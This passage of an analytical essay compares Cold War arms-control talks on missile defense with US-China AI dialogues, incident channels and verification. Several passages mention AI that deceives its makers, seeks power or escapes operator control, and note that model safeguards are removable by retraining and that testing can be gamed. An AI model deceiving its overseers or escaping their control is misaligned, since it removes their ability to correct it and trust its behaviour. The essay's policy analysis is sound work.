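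### Golden Dome and the return of the old fears

After 2002 the United States still said that its defenses were only for small attacks. President Trump dropped that limit in January 2025. In the executive order that began the program now called Golden Dome, he called for a defense against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", including interceptors in orbit to hit missiles in the boost phase. He also recalled Reagan's program and regretted its cancellation. The orbiting interceptors resemble the system that Weinberger wanted to deploy early in 1987, and Sakharov's objections to that system also apply to this one. The stations are exposed to attack, and the defender has to buy more of them if the attacker's missiles burn out faster.

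In a joint statement on strategic stability in May 2025, Russia and China responded by calling the plan deeply destabilizing. They accused the United States of rejecting the connection between offensive and defensive weapons, which is the premise behind linkage. They also objected to the parts of the plan meant to destroy missiles before launch. Trump's order does list such weapons alongside the orbiting interceptors.

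In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits of New START, the last treaty on American and Russian strategic weapons, for a year after it expired in February 2026 if the United States did the same. He added that American interceptors in space could undo the arrangement. Intentionally or not, his offer followed the formula from Sakharov's apartment, which was to begin with restraint and end it if the other side deployed missile defenses.

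The central fear is the same as in the worked example, that an attacker could destroy most of a country's missiles and use its shield to stop the rest. In 1967, Doty and Ruina had to explain this fear to the Soviets in Moscow. Russia and China now state it publicly themselves, which makes it harder to tell how much they really fear such an attack and how much they are using the fear as an argument. Russia has thousands of warheads and has been preparing countermeasures since the 1980s, and its planners must know that no shield now in prospect could stop a serious attack. But they cannot know what the United States will have in twenty years.

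China has better grounds for worry than Russia. Its arsenal is growing but is still much smaller than Russia's, so the same number of interceptors would stop a larger share of the missiles that survived a first strike. In the 1960s, China figured in this argument only as Washington's stated reason for Sentinel, and nobody asked Chinese scientists what they thought of it.

The American government has changed its position the most. In 1967 McNamara tried to persuade Kosygin that defending cities was dangerous, but by 2025 the White House was closer to Kosygin's view. Many American scientists still agree with McNamara. Russia objects to an American shield while keeping interceptors around Moscow, as the Soviet Union did in the 1980s. In 1972 each government had accepted that the other's defenses were a threat. Moscow still believes this about American defenses, and Beijing now does too, but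 neither Moscow nor Washington seems to see its own defenses as a threat.

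## Which lessons hold for American and Chinese talks on AI

Chinese and American experts have been meeting unofficially about AI since 2019, and in 2026 their governments resumed official talks after a break of about two years. The Cold War meetings suggest four lessons for these talks. Two of them, asking directly what worries the other side and expecting to revise one's own proposal, hold fairly well for AI. The third, choosing participants with access to leaders, is less useful now because private companies build the most advanced AI. The fourth is to follow talks with inspection or demonstration, but software is much harder to inspect than radars and lasers.

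### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) resemble Pugwash. Four computer scientists started them in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Most participants are academics, but some are company executives or former officials, such as Fu Ying, once a Chinese vice foreign minister. Each of the five meetings has ended with a public statement. The first four statements appear in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and the fifth appears in *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news release from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR.

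| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees for advanced systems, and research on verification |
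| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety testing, and red lines that an international body would help verify |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors using AI |

In London the scientists predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They proposed a legal compact, rather than voluntary promises, in which governments and developers would agree on the capability levels that would trigger testing and delay a model's release.

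However, the statements mostly concern dangers that both countries share, such as an AI system that deceives its makers or a terrorist who uses one. The London statement mentions the United States and China only as countries with a particular responsibility to coordinate. Participants may well have told each other in private what they feared from the other's government, but a consensus statement is unlikely to include such fears, since the other side would have to sign it. The IDAIS statements show only what everyone could accept, whereas the minutes of the 1967 SADS meeting show what people argued about before they settled on a list of questions.

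### The talks on national security

A smaller dialogue between the Washington think tank Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is more like SADS. It began in October 2019 and had met 14 times by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, have paid for it, and the teams have met in neutral countries, its organizers write in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, had led the American side for about two years when he described the talks at a Brookings event (2025).

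The dialogue has produced three reports on what each side means by common AI terms. Two American participants, David Edelman and Ryan Hass, discussed its record in *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast. Edelman said it rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust and lets experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Hass said some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and others made sudden progress. The Tsinghua organizers also describe halting progress. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, think the two countries could agree more easily on AI's social effects than on its military uses.

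These participants do voice fears about relations between the two countries. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, worries that governments will struggle to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that one country may mistake a cyber incident involving AI for intentional escalation. Edelman worries about the two countries "sleepwalking" into a conflict. Both fears are plausible and easy to voice politely, because they are about conflict caused by confusion rather than by anyone's intentions.

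Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, is more cautious about military AI. He recommends building on principles the two governments have already accepted instead of "rushing into substantive military dialogues", and he thinks neither side will soon be open about its nuclear forces. But he suggests that experts go through nuclear decisions and conflict scenarios step by step to find where AI would add risk, much as Ruina wanted to go through weapons one by one in 1967.

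*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) counts a dozen unofficial or semi-official discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. In October 2025, former officials and experts met in Beijing for four days to discuss semiconductors, AI and mobile networks. The *Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025) contains their joint recommendations. Scientists met in Singapore in May 2026, and the steering committee listed in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes all four founders of IDAIS. It is hard to say what any one meeting adds when the same people attend so many, as Soviet specialists did with Dartmouth and similar meetings.

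### The official talks

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Hass called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different agendas. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Sun calls this an important consensus but does not credit the unofficial talks with producing it.

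Official talks then lapsed until Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials met shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that September. On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

The two governments used different names for the technology. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. But the Chinese announcement the next day, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used "AI" in an otherwise nearly identical passage. That difference is harmless, but a more serious one arose in May, when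 both governments endorsed "strategic stability" and meant different things by it. Liu found this by comparing their accounts of the summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

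Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account contained one line on AI, about preventing security risks and keeping the technology "always under human control", and Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without explaining them. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, had hoped for more. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions.

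In the same interview, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official might answer that those attackers do not work for Beijing, or that an American lead is itself a threat. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

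### Whether a lead in AI is like a missile shield

Participants in the AI talks sometimes refer to the Cold War. In their Beijing statement, the IDAIS scientists wrote that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The evidence on the ABM Treaty does not support so large a claim, at least about the scientists' role. Edelman made the more modest point that the Americans and the Soviets were sometimes able to discuss their security despite their rivalry.

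*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, comes closest to comparing AI with missile defense. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country far enough ahead in AI could overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, so the rivals would sabotage its AI projects before it got that far. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

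An AI system could have this effect without intercepting missiles itself. It might help locate submarines and mobile launchers, disable the networks that carry a launch order, or design better interceptors. Any of these could greatly weaken a country's retaliation after a first strike, which is what country B feared in the first section's worked example.

Parts of Ruina and Gell-Mann's case against missile defense at Udaipur apply well to AI. They predicted that a government would answer its rival's defense by building more weapons, and that political pressure would make it copy the defense even against expert advice. Thorbecke describes a similar pressure in the American argument that, because of China, the country cannot slow down. An imperfect system could also help an attacker more than a defender. Finding three-quarters of an enemy's submarines could greatly help a country that strikes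 first, but does little for one already under full attack.

The argument from cost is harder to apply to AI. McNamara could estimate what it would cost the Soviets to defeat an American missile shield, but nobody can estimate what it would cost to offset a lead in AI. The country behind might catch up cheaply by copying published methods, or protect its deterrent by hiding more missiles. Even a very capable AI system would have to find nearly all of them, since one surviving warhead can destroy a city. But if AI systems begin to improve their successors quickly, a small lead might grow until the country behind could no longer afford a response. A government that expected this would have a strong reason to act early.

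Critics of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND questioned the parallel with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper appeared. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage of a data center would start the fighting. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that governments cannot reliably see how close a rival is to a breakthrough, so they might miss it or attack because of a false alarm. American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar when it was half built, but a photograph of a data center does not show what the models inside can do.

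Edelman objects to a different nuclear comparison, the proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He calls the idea powerful but says that AI was largely a private invention, so states have no monopoly on it. An ABM Treaty for AI would face the same problem. The United States and the Soviet Union could ban nationwide missile defenses because nobody else was building them and because interceptors had no civilian use. Companies sell AI to hospitals, banks and schools, so the United States and China would give up far more by banning the most advanced systems than the superpowers gave up under the ABM Treaty.

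Missile defense is therefore a better guide to how a rival may react to an AI lead than to what a treaty should contain. The scientists have said little in their public statements about the fear that an AI lead could threaten deterrence. Hendrycks signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai four months after his paper discussed that threat at length, but the statement is about AI systems that deceive the people who build them.

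### Asking what worries the other side

When Ruina asked the Soviets in 1967 what really worried them, their answers were indirect, but he learned more than he would have from the official Soviet position. The case for asking is at least as strong today, because the United States and China are suspicious of each other's reasons for discussing AI safety at all.

In her September column, Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technological rise. In July, Xi had called for human control of AI while objecting to "overstretching the national security concept". According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing. Some Americans are similarly suspicious of China. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong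 and Fedasiuk, 2026) presents Chinese diplomacy on AI as a threat to the American position.

If Chinese officials believe that "safety" is a euphemism for export controls, they will judge every American proposal by how it affects their supply of chips. A joint statement about terrorists and viruses does nothing to resolve that suspicion. An American delegation that never asks about chips will probably mistake Chinese reluctance for indifference to safety.

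Asking about particular cases would help, because general questions tend to get general answers. Americans could ask their Chinese colleagues which American actions would persuade them that a testing agreement was not a step toward new restrictions. Either side could ask the other what it would need to hear, and from whom, to believe that an AI agent that had broken into a hospital's network was out of control and not following orders. The second question would test Xiao's fear about malfunctions and could help officials decide what the incident channel is for.

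The answers would then need follow-up questions. Nobody asked General Shchukin in 1967 what he meant by the "dual capability" of missile defenses, and historians are still guessing. The Brookings and Tsinghua reports on terminology make such misunderstandings less likely, although a glossary cannot show why a term frightens someone.

Chinese experts are limited in what they can say, as Soviet experts were. *China US launch AI dialogue*, a survey of Chinese opinion around the May summit, notes that the experts' views are not official policy but help shape the debate in China, so they are worth hearing despite these limits. In her essay, Xiao criticizes Washington for treating AI as a race but does not criticize Beijing's policy. American critics noticed the same one-sidedness in the Committee of Soviet Scientists. Xiao's fear of accidents may still be sincere, as Velikhov's doubts about lasers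 apparently were.

Americans cannot speak freely either, since former officials cannot discuss secrets and company researchers cannot discuss much of what their employers know. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that unofficial talks could reveal how capable a country's AI is when its government has good reasons to keep that confidential. Participants can also give away secrets by describing their country's fears. If a Chinese expert said that Beijing was most afraid of American AI finding its submarines, the Pentagon would learn where to invest. This risk probably kept some Soviets quiet in 1967, and AI does not change it. Participants can lower the risk by asking what would reassure the other side, since the answer need not identify a weakness.

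### Choosing people with access to leaders

The reports in Timerbaev's file show that participants with access to their government could matter without persuading anyone, by telling it that the other side kept raising a subject. Chinese scientists seem to have this kind of access. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, and three months later he warned a conference in Shanghai that humans might lose control of AI that improves itself, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter's account of the conference. After the IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS says that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but officials can do that without committing to anything.

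In September 2026 the Chinese government added loss of control to its AI safety framework. The scientists had been warning about this for years, but as with the ABM Treaty, it is hard to tell how much they influenced the decision, because the government had other reasons for it. Chinese researchers were publishing about 60 percent more papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025. And, as Thorbecke points out, the Communist Party cares so much about control that it has little reason to tolerate machines it cannot control.

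Scientists' access to leaders also matters less than it used to. In 1964 hardly anyone in Moscow was thinking about a ban on missile defense, so a scientist could help by bringing the idea home. Trump and Xi have already discussed AI several times in 2026, but they lack details, such as what should count as an incident.

Private companies hold much of that detail. Shchukin knew about Soviet missile defense because he helped run the state's weapons program. No Chinese or American official has comparable knowledge of every leading AI lab. Companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. A former under secretary of defense who can get a message to the White House may still not know what an unreleased model did in recent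 testing.

Only one person, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, signed any of the first four IDAIS statements as an employee of a leading American AI developer. The Chinese signatories include senior people from Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent. So the Chinese industry has taken part more widely than the American one, and some of the most important companies in both countries are missing.

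Company scientists can also act on what they hear without going through a president. Tang Jie signed the Venice statement in 2024 as Zhipu's chief scientist. In late 2026 he said that self-improving AI would require international cooperation, and Zhipu reviewed the security of its GLM 5.3 model before releasing it in stages. The dialogue may have had nothing to do with this, since Zhipu also had customers and regulators to consider. Still, a company can within weeks change how it releases a model, much faster than anyone in Moscow or Washington could change a missile program.

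The Cold War talks also showed a drawback of choosing participants for their access to government. In 1987 Sakharov, who had no office to lose, could publicly oppose linkage, while Velikhov apparently defended it. A delegation made up entirely of well-connected people is likely to hear and repeat what both governments already think, so it would be sensible to include a few people who have no official position to protect.

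### Revising one's own proposal

The Soviets were most interested in the American argument in December 1967, when Wiesner accepted that limits on missile defense had to go together with limits on offensive missiles. The closest parallel for AI is whether to discuss safety separately from chips. Thorbecke thinks the two governments should discuss them separately, because nobody should trade chip access for promises about dangers that threaten everyone.

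The Cold War record gives some support to both views. Wiesner made progress by accepting a link between issues that had a strategic reason behind it. Gorbachev got a treaty on medium-range missiles by dropping a link that had no such reason.

The same test applies to particular AI proposals. Suppose the United States proposed that both countries stop training more powerful models for two years. If American models were ahead, the pause would preserve their lead, while tighter export controls would make it harder for China to prepare for the end of the pause. The Soviets were cool toward the American freeze proposal of 1964 for much the same reason. The US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen summit, so a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to raise chips in response to such a proposal.

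An agreement to warn each other about accidents is different because China would give up nothing in the competition by reporting that an AI agent had escaped its operators' control, and it would get the same warnings in return. If Beijing refused to set up the channel until Washington sold it better chips, it would be using the channel as a bargaining tool. Americans who want separate talks on safety are therefore right about accidents and testing methods, but they should expect to make concessions if they propose limits on what AI can do.

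China might have to revise its position as well. Many Chinese companies release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. The scientists in London pointed out that nobody can take back such a release. Some Chinese companies have already become more careful. Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of one of its models. China might reasonably offer to delay the riskiest releases in return for American flexibility on chips, although neither government has proposed such an exchange.

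The speed of AI progress makes an agreement both more likely to need revision and harder to revise. Eight years passed between Udaipur and the ABM Treaty, but the basic facts about warheads and interceptors changed slowly enough that the argument against missile defense still held. The official AI talks lapsed for about two years. According to the London statement, AI systems went from well below expert level to better than experts at planning and troubleshooting biology lab work in about the same length of time. A limit based on the models of 2024 would have been out of date before anyone could sign it. It may be better to negotiate how to update a limit than to argue over its first value. The ABM Treaty had a joint commission that dealt with new problems, but an equivalent for AI would have to meet far more often.

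Public statements may get in the way too. A scientist who has signed a list of red lines will find it awkward to say a year later that one of them was in the wrong place. IDAIS has changed its subject from meeting to meeting, so readers of its statements cannot tell whether anyone conceded a point or the group moved on. In his discussion paper, Wiesner stated plainly what the Americans had come to accept, and the Soviets noticed at once. Either side in the AI talks could write a similar page before each meeting.

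### Inspection and demonstration

In one respect AI is easier to inspect than a Soviet laser. The Americans who went to Sary Shagan in 1989 had waited more than two years for permission. When a Chinese company releases its model's weights, American researchers can download the model immediately and test it for as long as they like, without a host controlling what they can inspect. Chinese researchers also run such tests. Thorbecke reports in her December column that a safety lab in Shanghai examined five leading models with public weights and found early, measurable signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of human control.

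Companies have also begun to disclose more of their testing. Between 2021 and mid-September 2026, developers published a safety report with only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases. In the following weeks, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations, and DeepSeek hired an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. These disclosures are voluntary, and the companies choose what to include, but American experts can check parts of them.

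It is hard to prove much about an AI model by testing it. Visitors to Krasnoyarsk and Sary Shagan learned most from physical features that the Soviets could not easily change or fake, such as antenna spacing and mirror size. Software has few such features. A company can show inspectors one version of a model and run another. It can copy a model to a second building in a few hours, and someone else can retrain a public model to remove its safeguards, which the scientists in London described as "fragile and routinely bypassed". Testers may also miss a dangerous ability because they did not ask in the right way.

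The most worrying models are also likely to be the ones outsiders cannot see. Alibaba's strongest model is closed, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly concerned about powerful models their companies have not released. In 1989 the Americans were right about the lasers they saw, but they did not see Omega-2M, a much stronger laser elsewhere on the range. Someone who tested every public Chinese model could similarly miss a stronger one that is not public.

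Nor can satellites count AI systems as they counted missile launchers. They can find large data centers, and inspectors might count the chips inside, but the same chips can train a model for cyberattacks or answer customers' questions. Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, so the chips on Chinese soil are an incomplete measure of what China can train. (The new American restrictions are partly an attempt to stop this.)

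Dong Ting, another Tsinghua researcher, wants scientists to work out checks that would not expose a model's weights or a company's trade secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong asks whether trust should depend on goodwill or on mechanisms that make deception "harder and more costly". Making deception harder is a sensible standard, and the ABM Treaty's rule on radars met it. The rule made the Soviet violation at Krasnoyarsk visible from space years before the radar could work, though it could not reveal what the Soviets intended there. AI has no equivalent yet, which is why the IDAIS scientists called for research on verification in Venice in 2024.

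More modest demonstrations are possible now. American and Chinese testers could examine the same public model and compare results. If one team found a dangerous ability that the other had missed, both would learn something about testing without revealing a secret model. This would fit the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected. The two governments could also rehearse using the incident channel by sending a mock alert at an inconvenient hour to see who answers, how long it takes and whether the reply makes it easier to believe that the incident was an accident.

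Even these steps might meet the objection Velikhov faced in 1987, when party officials saw no reason to prove to the Americans that Soviet lasers were weak. A government that wants its rival to think its AI is powerful may be as reluctant to publish a disappointing test result as an alarming one.
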